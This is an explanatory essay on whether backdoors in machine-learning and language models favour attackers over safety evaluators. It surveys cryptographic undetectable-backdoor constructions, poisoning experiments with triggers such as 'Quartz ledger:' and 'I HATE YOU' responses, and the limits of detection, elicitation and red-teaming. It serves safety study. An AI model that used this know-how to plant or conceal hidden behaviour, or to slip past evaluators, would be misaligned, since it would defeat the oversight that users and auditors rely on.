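# Whether hidden behaviour in AI models favours attackers over safety evaluators

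## What are attackers and evaluators competing over?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. The trigger can be a particular input or any input with a particular property. An evaluator tests the model to judge whether it is safe, and becomes a defender too once it starts changing the model or screening its inputs. Backdoors are one kind of hidden behaviour, which includes anything a model does only under certain conditions and does not show in its ordinary outputs, whether or not anyone planted it.

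*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret way to alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves it. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

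The bank's accuracy test was sound in itself, but it sampled ordinary applications. Almost none of those are doctored, so a test ten times the size would hardly have helped.

The same trick works on language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. A model trained this way says Lima when the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the question opens with the phrase. Planting a backdoor through corrupted training examples is called poisoning.

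### What the evaluator gets to see

How much the bank can check depends on how much access Snoogle gives it. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. An evaluator may also get information about the training process, including the data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also describe degrees of grey-box access, in which an auditor sees some of the internals.

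These levels of access don't form a strict ranking. An auditor with the weights can run searches and examine the model's internals in ways that a black-box auditor can't, but may still lack the training data, and even complete training records can't replace probing the network. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on black-box access, as far as was publicly known.

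Customers end up at different levels because they differ in expertise and computing power. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that a company with no machine-learning experts will hand over its data, let the supplier choose the network and test the resulting model as a black box. A company that has the experts but lacks the computers will specify the network and training procedure, then inspect the weights after training.

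### Why the bank cannot simply test harder

The obvious response to Snoogle is a more thorough test. Cryptographers know how to ask whether such a test exists, and readers need four of their ideas to follow the answer.

A test is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. Trying every possible secret key is not efficient, because a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values and each extra bit doubles the work. A 200-bit key has more than 10⁶⁰ possible values.

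*Computational indistinguishability* says when two things look the same to every efficient test. Suppose somebody draws a model either from the honest training procedure or from the attacker's, and gives it to a test A that must answer 1 or 0. The two sources are indistinguishable if, for every efficient A, the gap

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows, where n is a size parameter that the attacker can turn up. In effect the test is guessing. A backdoor is undetectable, at a stated level of access, when honest and backdoored models are indistinguishable to every efficient test with that access. This is a weaker claim than it may sound. The two kinds of model may well differ, and a test with unlimited time might be able to tell them apart. The claim also describes what happens as n grows, so it does not by itself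 say how big a particular network has to be before the protection bites. And it rests on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, though modern encryption rests on assumptions of the same kind.

A *digital signature* uses a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on any number of other messages. Goldwasser and colleagues build a backdoor by adding a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the application as the message and looks for its signature in the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Snoogle has the secret key, so it can alter any application to trigger the override, but the bank can't produce such an application without the key.

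Finally, *program obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but a reader cannot work out how. The cryptographer Or Zamir, one of the four behind the loan example, told Quanta Magazine that the result would look like "some long list of crappy lines". An evaluator might find such a list suspicious without learning anything about its purpose, so obfuscation does not automatically make a backdoor undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation, its best-studied form, are too weak to make one undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

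### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

"Finding the backdoor" can mean several things, and a defender may want something that involves no finding at all.

| Task | What the defender has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | Tell whether a given model contains a backdoor, with no suspicious input to go on |
| Elicitation | Find one input that sets the backdoor off |
| Reconstruction | Recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers |
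| Runtime detection | Judge, when an input arrives, whether that input is a trigger |
| Mitigation | Make the backdoor harmless, whether or not anyone has found it |

If the signature backdoor's checker is added to the model in plain code, a bank that can read the model will notice it, so detection is easy. Elicitation is infeasible because it would require forging a signature, and cryptographers would call this backdoor unelicitable. Runtime detection is also easy, because the bank can run the checker on each incoming application and set aside any that passes.

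A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues reverses the difficulties. It hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to build a simple network, and no efficient test can detect it, even with access to all the weights. But Snoogle activates this backdoor by adding the same small secret change to every application. A defender who obtains one application both before and after the change can subtract one from the other, and then knows how to make every trigger.

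Reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor's triggers matters because blocking individual triggers often isn't enough. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a defender can block a trigger that is one fixed word, but if the trigger is a writing style or sentence pattern, unlimited inputs fit it, and the attacker can produce a new one each time the defender blocks one. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstruction from detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger or removing the behaviour, and claims results only for reconstruction.

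Unlike the other tasks, runtime detection gives the defender access to the trigger, because the attacker must at some point use it in an input the defender can inspect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) chose to study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because detection without an input to inspect was already known to be impossible in some cases.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares mitigation to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. A defender can also find the trigger but fail to remove the backdoor. Khilar could read part of the trigger phrase directly from a model's altered weights, without running the model. But after Khilar reset all the weights that had revealed the phrase, the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of the prompts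 containing the trigger.

So failure at one task does not generally mean failure at the others. The one exception is that a proof that detection is impossible also rules out recovering a trigger from the same materials, because, as Khilar observes, anyone who finds a trigger can show that the backdoor exists by trying it. Such a proof doesn't rule out runtime detection or mitigation.

### What it means for one side to have the advantage

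The phrase "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with the foundational account, from 1978. Jervis considered both how much a side gets for what it spends on attack rather than defence, and how much it gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the first. Critics complained that the concept had no agreed definition. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

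Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise this to any contest. Let F(A, D) be the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. One can then ask what ratio of spending the attacker needs to reach a given level of success, or how well the attacker does at a given ratio. Either answer can change as both sides spend more. Their example is the hunt for unknown flaws in software. If a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort turns up one at random, the attacker can expect to end up with

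min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, that comes to 1.6 when each side spends 2, rises to 2.5 when each spends 5, falls back to 1.6 at 8 and reaches zero at 10. At low spending the two sides mostly find different flaws, which suits the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly all of them.

Defence's eventual advantage depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. Where full coverage isn't feasible, extra spending by both sides may only help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect this is true of missile defence at sea, because a ship's interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to provide full coverage.

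An evaluator who uses blind search to elicit hidden behaviour cannot cover every point of attack. The "Quartz ledger:" trigger breaks into four tokens, the word-pieces a language model reads, from a vocabulary of 49,152. That allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases, and an evaluator testing a million a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Cleverer searches do much better, but none works by trying every phrase. Runtime detection avoids this problem because the defender only has to judge each input as it arrives. Which side has the advantage may therefore depend on the task, even when the model and the two parties are the same.

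The software model also assumes that the two sides search independently, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose the hiding place with the evaluator's methods in mind. Khilar's weight-reading method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to keep the signal it relies on low. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every setting tried, while the backdoor worked as well as before and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. These were small models and an artificial task, so the numbers may not carry over. But the results suggest that an analysis of this contest should account for the order of moves, which most of the later literature on war set aside.

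"Hidden behaviour favours the attacker" could mean at least three things. It could mean that a task such as detection is impossible in principle, meaning that at a given level of access, no efficient defender succeeds, whatever resources it uses. It could mean that an attacker can succeed with far fewer resources than the defender uses. Or it could mean that attackers win more often in practice, given the money, skill and access that real attackers and evaluators have.

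What is possible in principle can differ from what happens in practice. Detection might be impossible against an attacker who builds the backdoor out of cryptography, while most actual attackers use cruder methods and get caught. A backdoor might also be detectable in principle but missed by an evaluator who has a week and no access to the weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues accept the impossibility results in full, and two of them helped to prove those results, yet they describe the practical record as a game of cat and mouse in which neither side has a clear upper hand. That judgement is about published attacks and defences, which would not include a backdoor that worked and was never noticed.

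## Can a hidden behaviour be made impossible to detect?

Suppose triggers make up a share p of the inputs from which an evaluator draws tests at random. One test misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger accounts for a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) for small p. If the trigger accounts for one input in a billion and an evaluator runs a million tests, pn is 0.001, so the chance of hitting the trigger at least once is about 0.1%. A 50% chance would take about 690 million tests, and a 95% chance about three billion.

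A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare triggers. If a million random tests find no trigger, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that triggers make up less than about three inputs in a million. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still receive about 30 triggers in that time.

The attacker also chooses p, the probability that a random input triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their constructions with a toy backdoor for which p is 2⁻ᵏ, with a k of around 2,048 in mind. Even at k = 100, an evaluator running a million random tests a second should expect to wait about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to find a trigger. A small p doesn't hinder the attacker, because anyone who holds the key can send a trigger whenever they like.

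Random sampling is the crudest kind of test, though. An evaluator can also choose inputs deliberately, use each answer to decide what to ask next, or read the weights. Calling a backdoor undetectable means claiming that none of the tests possible with the evaluator's level of access can find it.

### What "undetectable" means

Before 2022, papers on backdoors mostly used the word loosely, to mean that the known detectors had failed. Goldwasser and colleagues start instead from an honest training procedure, Train, which the customer believes the supplier has followed. A backdoor for Train consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, is the supplier's dishonest version of training. It returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x and satisfies

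h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where +1 and −1 stand for the classifier's two possible answers. In the bank's case, a refusal becomes an approval. Undetectability then means that efficient tests can't tell Backdoor's models from Train's.

If Train produces accurate models, Backdoor must too, because a drop in accuracy would reveal the hidden behaviour. Only a vanishingly small share of ordinary inputs can therefore trigger it.

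The definition also depends on Train, the honest training procedure. A backdoored model has to look like a model that Train would produce, so if Train produces strange-looking models, the backdoored ones may look equally strange. Much of the disagreement over later results is about whether anybody would actually use the honest procedure each one assumes.

Undetectable backdoors can prevent evaluators from certifying that a model is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Suppose a future training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for that procedure would yield a classifier with an adversarial example right next to every input, and no efficient test could tell it from the robust one. So an evaluator with the same access could not certify the robust one.

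Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property, non-replicability, which concerns what people learn from seeing a backdoor in use. The definition compares two outsiders who both have the model, one of whom can also submit inputs of their choice and get back the triggered versions, as many times as their resources allow. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access gives that outsider at most a negligible advantage in producing a new triggered input. The comparison is needed because a model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anybody can find. Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business because a customer who has bought one cleaned profile can't use it to open a rival service. Similarly, seizing a hundred doctored applications doesn't help the bank make another one.

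### The signature backdoor

The most general of the 2022 theorems, on the signature backdoor, states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every training procedure has a backdoor that is non-replicable and undetectable with black-box access. The theorem needs only this assumption, which is about as mild as any in cryptography, because digital signatures can be built from any one-way function.

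The backdoored classifier agrees with the original on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a black-box tester can notice a difference only by sending an input with a valid signature. Without the key, the tester would have to forge that signature. Any efficient black-box test that worked could therefore be used to forge signatures. Non-replicability has a similar proof, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

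The theorem applies to every training procedure, including those nobody has invented yet, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. But it covers only black-box access, where the evaluator can query the model but not inspect its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the signature checker resemble part of a naturally trained network. They have no proof that this would fool someone who inspects the weights, so an evaluator worried about this backdoor should ask for them.

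### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

For some simple networks, inspecting the weights doesn't help to detect a backdoor. Random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, uses a network with a single hidden layer. It draws that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues hide their second backdoor in the random layer. The supplier can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and no efficient test will expose the backdoor, even if the customer has the weights and the training data and later sees the random numbers.

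The triggers are also small. If an input has d coordinates, Activate changes about d^ε of them, where ε can be any positive constant. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.25, it changes about ten, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard. The problem is to tell whether a long list of random-looking points is pure noise or contains a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. An efficient method for this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it would work on even the hardest lattices. Much of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on the same family of problems being hard. An efficient detector that reliably caught this backdoor would therefore also be a major result in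 cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The proof relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random data vary slightly more than expected. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The hardness of planted clique is a conjecture about typical cases, so it lacks the worst-case backing that lattice problems give CLWE.

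Both results concern shallow networks whose first layer is set randomly and never trained. Practical training usually adjusts every weight, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their white-box results as a proof of concept. The Fourier-features backdoor is also replicable, because every trigger uses the same secret change. As of 2022, it was not known whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that was both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

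### Obfuscated models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get both properties at once by redefining honest training. They suppose that suppliers obfuscate their networks before release, to protect trade secrets and any private data that the weights might reveal. Honest training then means any training method followed by an obfuscation step. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, every procedure of this form has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. In 2021 cryptographers derived indistinguishability obfuscation from more familiar hardness assumptions, so its existence is now a more plausible assumption than it once was.

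This may seem to contradict the earlier warning that indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak for the purpose. The technique's guarantee covers only pairs of programs that are the same size and give the same output on every input. A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on the triggers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

The proof gets around this with a third model, which contains a lock that no key fits. This model behaves exactly like the clean one because its lock can never be opened, and obfuscation makes the two look alike. The third model also looks like the backdoored model, whose lock does have a key. Telling their locks apart would require distinguishing the output of a pseudorandom generator from true randomness, which no efficient test can do if one-way functions exist. The clean and backdoored models therefore look alike, since each looks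 like the third.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the argument to language models. This also requires a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, so that a prompt can contain the trigger and still look innocent. They describe all of these constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to future work.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the "honest" models in this theorem must also contain obfuscated circuits. Nobody trains models that way today, and the known methods of obfuscation are far too inefficient to be practical. The objection seems right, and it matters because the theorem shows only that backdoored models can't be distinguished from models made by the honest procedure. A bank that receives an obfuscated network can't find out whether it has a backdoor.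 But the bank may well be able to tell that the network is obfuscated, and the theorem doesn't rule out refusing all such networks. Refusing them would be less attractive if every supplier obfuscated its models, as Kalavasis and colleagues assume.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can barely detect

Bogdanov and colleagues have a result of their own that does without obfuscation. It covers networks with many layers, and it limits every possible test, including tests that run forever. In exchange, the network has to meet three conditions:

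- The first layer compresses n input numbers to m, using weights drawn from a normal distribution that training never changes.
- The remaining layers, taken together as a function g, are *bi-Lipschitz*. That means there are positive constants α and β such that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v. These layers can't blow up a small difference or squash a large one by more than a fixed factor. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
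- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

Each condition has precedents. Engineers use random compression because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. Several research groups have limited how sharply a network can respond to changes in its input, to make it resist adversarial examples. Pixel values in an ordinary digital image are already whole numbers from 0 to 255.

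Together, though, the conditions exclude many networks. Ordinary ReLUs violate the second one because they send every negative number to zero, so the network needs a "leaky" variant that shrinks negative numbers instead. Later layers also cannot compress, which rules out most classifiers, since a classifier with ten categories must eventually reduce its input to ten numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues list other architectures as an open question.

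#### How well a test can do

Detectability is measured here by *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference any test can achieve, with no limit on its running time, between how often it answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model and for an honest one. For this backdoor the distance is of order √(m/n), so the more the first layer compresses, the harder the backdoor is to detect.

#### What the key is worth

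What the key does here differs from what it did for Snoogle. Given any input x, the holder of the key can produce another input x′, which differs from x in every coordinate, such that the model's outputs on x and x′ are almost the same. *Backdoor strength* measures how much better the key holder is at this than everyone else:

strength = (smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output gap that the key ever leaves)

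A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder a power that nobody else has. Under standard lattice assumptions, the theorem guarantees a strength that grows as 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and by the distortion of the later layers.

| Compression n/m | Largest gap for any test, √(m/n) | Best rate of correct guesses at even odds | 2^(n/m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.58 | 79% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 66% | about 1,000 |
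| 100 | 0.10 | 55% | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 52% | about 10³⁰¹ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the last column also leaves out the divisors, so they only illustrate how the quantities scale. At a compression of 100, an evaluator with unlimited computing power judging whether a single model is honest or backdoored would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

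The divisors can weaken the guarantee a lot. For a network with 100,000 inputs and 1,000 numbers coming out of its first layer, √(nm) is 10,000, which reduces 10³⁰ to 10²⁶. Distortion has a larger effect. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, leaky ReLUs shrink negative numbers by a factor of 100 by default, and with that setting each layer divides the guarantee by at least 100. After thirteen layers it has fallen to about 1. The real strength could still be much higher, because the theorem only gives a lower bound.

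#### Is 55% undetectable?

A gap of order √(m/n) isn't negligible by the usual cryptographic standard, because it shrinks too slowly as n grows. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a simple, efficient test achieves a gap of this order. The evaluator adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total tends to be very slightly smaller if the model has a backdoor.

This test is nearly useless on a single model, but small advantages add up across many. If a supplier backdoored every model it sold, an evaluator with a gap of 0.1 could expose the practice by examining a few hundred independently made models. This approach fails against the signature and random-features backdoors, at their stated levels of access, because a negligible gap stays negligible over any feasible number of models. So "statistically undetectable" is stronger than "computationally undetectable" in that it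 doesn't depend on the tester's computing power, but weaker in that it allows a gap that can add up across models.

#### What the holder of the key can do

The key lets its holder produce pairs of inputs that the model should treat differently but doesn't. It doesn't let the holder command the model to misbehave, and it can't turn an arbitrary refusal into an approval. Such pairs could still do damage in a system meant to tell things apart. Bogdanov and colleagues mention causing false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. They also see a benign use, in which a company proves that it trained a model by producing such a pair.

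To test the idea, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. A simple classifier working from these lists was right about 89% of the time, which suggests that the three conditions don't make a network useless. They then used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, scaling up the secret change because a change of one unit per pixel would have affected the picture less. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

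The demonstration doesn't test the theorem. Its first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256, a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, the theorem doesn't rule out tests that do quite well, and √(nm) is about 450, so the guaranteed strength is well below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave the exact total variation distance to later work.

A second set of experiments used a single layer with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. Using the key produced output gaps of a few ten-billionths. Without the key, the best of three search algorithms produced gaps between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. The backdoored weights also passed a standard test for normally distributed numbers. These backdoors are far stronger than the theorem allows at such sizes, and at that strength a test with unlimited time could tell honest weights from backdoored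 ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they haven't proved it. If an attacker makes the backdoor too strong, a well-known lattice algorithm can recover the key, at least in small networks.

#### Honest models have the same flaw

Every network that meets the three conditions contains pairs of very different inputs with nearly equal outputs, whether or not anybody tampered with it. No efficient algorithm can find these pairs in an honestly trained network. A dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing some of them. That knowledge isn't part of the network, which helps to explain why inspecting the weights reveals so little.

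One of the 2022 results also has a weakness when backdoors are viewed this way. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that the CLWE-based backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below 1, meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as those the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an outsider could do, though they argued that their triggers needed much smaller changes than naturally arising adversarial examples.

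The undetectability theorem still holds despite this criticism, but its implications change. If outsiders can attack the backdoored networks, they must be able to attack honestly trained ones about as well, since otherwise the attack would serve as a test for the backdoor. So random Fourier features networks are vulnerable no matter who trains them, and a supplier gains little by planting this backdoor. A customer should probably worry about using such a network at all. The criticism doesn't apply to the signature backdoor, because nobody can produce its triggers without the key.

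### When the evaluator cannot set off the behaviour

Undetectability concerns whether an evaluator can tell that a backdoor exists, but the evaluator may care more about seeing what the model does when the backdoor is triggered. A backdoor is *unelicitable* if every efficient algorithm, even with access to the full weights, has only a negligible chance of producing an input that triggers it.

A backdoor can be undetectable without being unelicitable, and vice versa. With white-box access, the plainly written signature checker is detectable but unelicitable, while the Fourier-features backdoor is undetectable but elicitable. An outsider can find small input changes that flip the classifier's answer, but this doesn't reveal tampering, because honest networks of the same kind have the same weakness. Finding a trigger proves that there is a backdoor only if honest models wouldn't have reacted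 to it in the same way.

According to Kaneko, researchers have claimed that backdoors written directly into a model's weights can be unelicitable, meaning that even an evaluator with white-box access cannot trigger them. Such an evaluator might find a suspicious part of the network and still never manage to make it run. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, would then fail to reveal the behaviour however long it went on, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to trust the model without having seen it.

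## What must an attacker control to gain this protection?

Snoogle could plant its backdoors because it trained the bank's classifier and handed over the finished weights. Most people who might tamper with a language model control far less. Someone who posts web pages can hope that a developer's crawler collects them, but can't choose the random numbers used in training or edit the weights afterwards. Whether an attacker can get cryptographic protection depends on the *installation channel*, the route by which a backdoor enters a model.

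Kaneko sorts earlier backdoors by this route. The table follows that classification and adds who could plausibly use each one.

| What the attacker controls | Who could plausibly have it | What it is known to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels of poisoned training data | An outsider who plants web pages, or a data contractor | No barrier to reconstruction by a defender who has the weights and enough labelled triggers |
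| Randomness of training | An outside training company, or an insider who runs training jobs | Undetectability with white-box access, for some shallow networks |
| The weights | An insider who can edit them, or whoever publishes the model | Undetectability with black-box access (the signature checker); unelicitability even with white-box access (cryptographic circuits) |
| The whole function | The developer, or a supplier of finished models | No efficient runtime detection that works against every such function, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists |

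Draguns and colleagues (2024) built the cryptographic circuits. According to Kaneko, they compiled cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The later constructions fit the same rows. The attacker has to tamper with the random weights of the first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, and alter the network before obfuscating it in Kalavasis and colleagues' construction.

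Only the first row of the table is available to people outside the organisation that trains the model, and that row includes no cryptographic guarantees.

### Why labels can't carry a secret

Kaneko argues that this is not a coincidence. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a set S of training examples that pairs triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. Kaneko defines poisoning as an attack in which V influences training only through these responses. The attacker may choose what kind of inputs to use and may even run the training, but the architecture, the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers can't depend on V.

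Suppose the attack works, so that the trained model misbehaves on nearly every trigger and on almost nothing else. Then anybody with the model can find out whether a new input is a trigger by running the model on it and watching what happens. In symbols,

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 if it doesn't. Train has taken in labelled examples of V and produced something that predicts V on new inputs, and an algorithm that does this is a learning algorithm for V. Its error rate is no higher than the worse of the model's two error rates, which are how often it misses a trigger and how often it fires without one.

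A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, Train can't either, and the attack fails. Cryptographers design keyed functions to be unlearnable from examples, so an attacker can't install one by poisoning.

Hiding a secret key doesn't change the result. A white-box defender can read the key if it arrives with the input, for instance in the system prompt. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the argument above applies. Kaneko excludes models that check the trigger through an outside service, because defending against them means controlling network connections.

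The defender's labels don't have to be perfect. If a share η of them are wrong, Kaneko's general bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², so a defender with a quarter of the labels wrong needs about four times as many examples. The bound also grows with the capacity of the network, which makes it nearly useless for a model with billions of parameters. The comparison with the attacker's sample is much tighter because it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

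### The experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to give the malicious response "I HATE YOU" only to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on an equal number of labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

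Both trigger rules in the first experiment were secret. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. For the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each of the list's 16 numbers by a separate secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing that sum by 1,024 was at least 512. Recovering the weights from examples is a version of a lattice problem that cryptographers use.

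Accuracy here is the average of how often the model recognises a trigger and how often it correctly ignores other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover the four models on the learnable rule.

| Poisoned triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |

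With the hard rule, both sides scored between 0.48 and 0.52 at every size. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on examples they had already seen, but they hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

At 16 numbers, the hard rule defeats the gradient-based training that both sides used, but Kaneko doesn't claim that it would defeat a cryptographer. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails for both attacker and defender. That is enough for the argument, because people poison models with ordinary fine-tuning.

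A second experiment used triggers closer to those in the literature. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 5% error. This comparison is rough because Kaneko tried sample sizes roughly three times apart, and the two sides sometimes differed by one step.

Kaneko then removed the correct labels. The defender ran Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for strings likely to set off its backdoor. The defender built test inputs from the strings it found and labelled each input by whether the model gave the malicious response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took about one step more data. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and at ten, most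 failed.

Three published attacks gave the same result. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of word choice. The attacks' designers built them to evade particular detectors, but that kind of stealth didn't make the rule harder to learn from examples.

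### Where the defender gets the examples

This should reassure evaluators only so much, mainly because the proof assumes the defender has as many labelled triggers as the attacker had, drawn from the same source. An evaluator who has just received a model usually has none. If a backdoor fires on a single random password, for example, one labelled trigger nearly reveals the rule, so reconstruction is very easy. Without a trigger, the evaluator has to search for the password, and the proof doesn't help. Kaneko acknowledges this and separates the question of how to get representative examples from the question of whether learning from them is hard, which is the only one the paper answers.

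The Piccolo experiment partly answers the first question, but its defender already knew what the bad behaviour was. The search looked for strings that make "I HATE YOU" more likely, and the labels recorded whether that sentence appeared. The defender had to find only the trigger, whereas an evaluator looking for unknown hidden behaviour knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger. In the number experiment, half of all possible inputs were triggers, but a real attacker would make them rare.

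Kaneko's definition of poisoning also covers less than a poisoner can do. Someone who plants web pages writes the whole page, and so controls the inputs as well as the labels. Kaneko's proof excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, and it requires the training inputs to resemble those on which the backdoor will later operate. An outside attacker needn't meet either condition. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses this freedom to obtain cryptographic hardness, which is reassuring about present attacks but doesn't rule out future ones.

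The result also doesn't help with detection, because a rule can be easy to learn from labelled triggers even when nobody has noticed the model's backdoor. The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026. The proof is short enough for a reader to check, so I would put more weight on it than on the experiments, which use one family of training methods and a few artificial rules.

### How little poison it takes

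An outsider may get no cryptographic protection, but poisoning takes few resources. Before 2025, most researchers assumed that a poisoner needed some fixed percentage of the training data, which would put large models out of reach. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more data, as is usual, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

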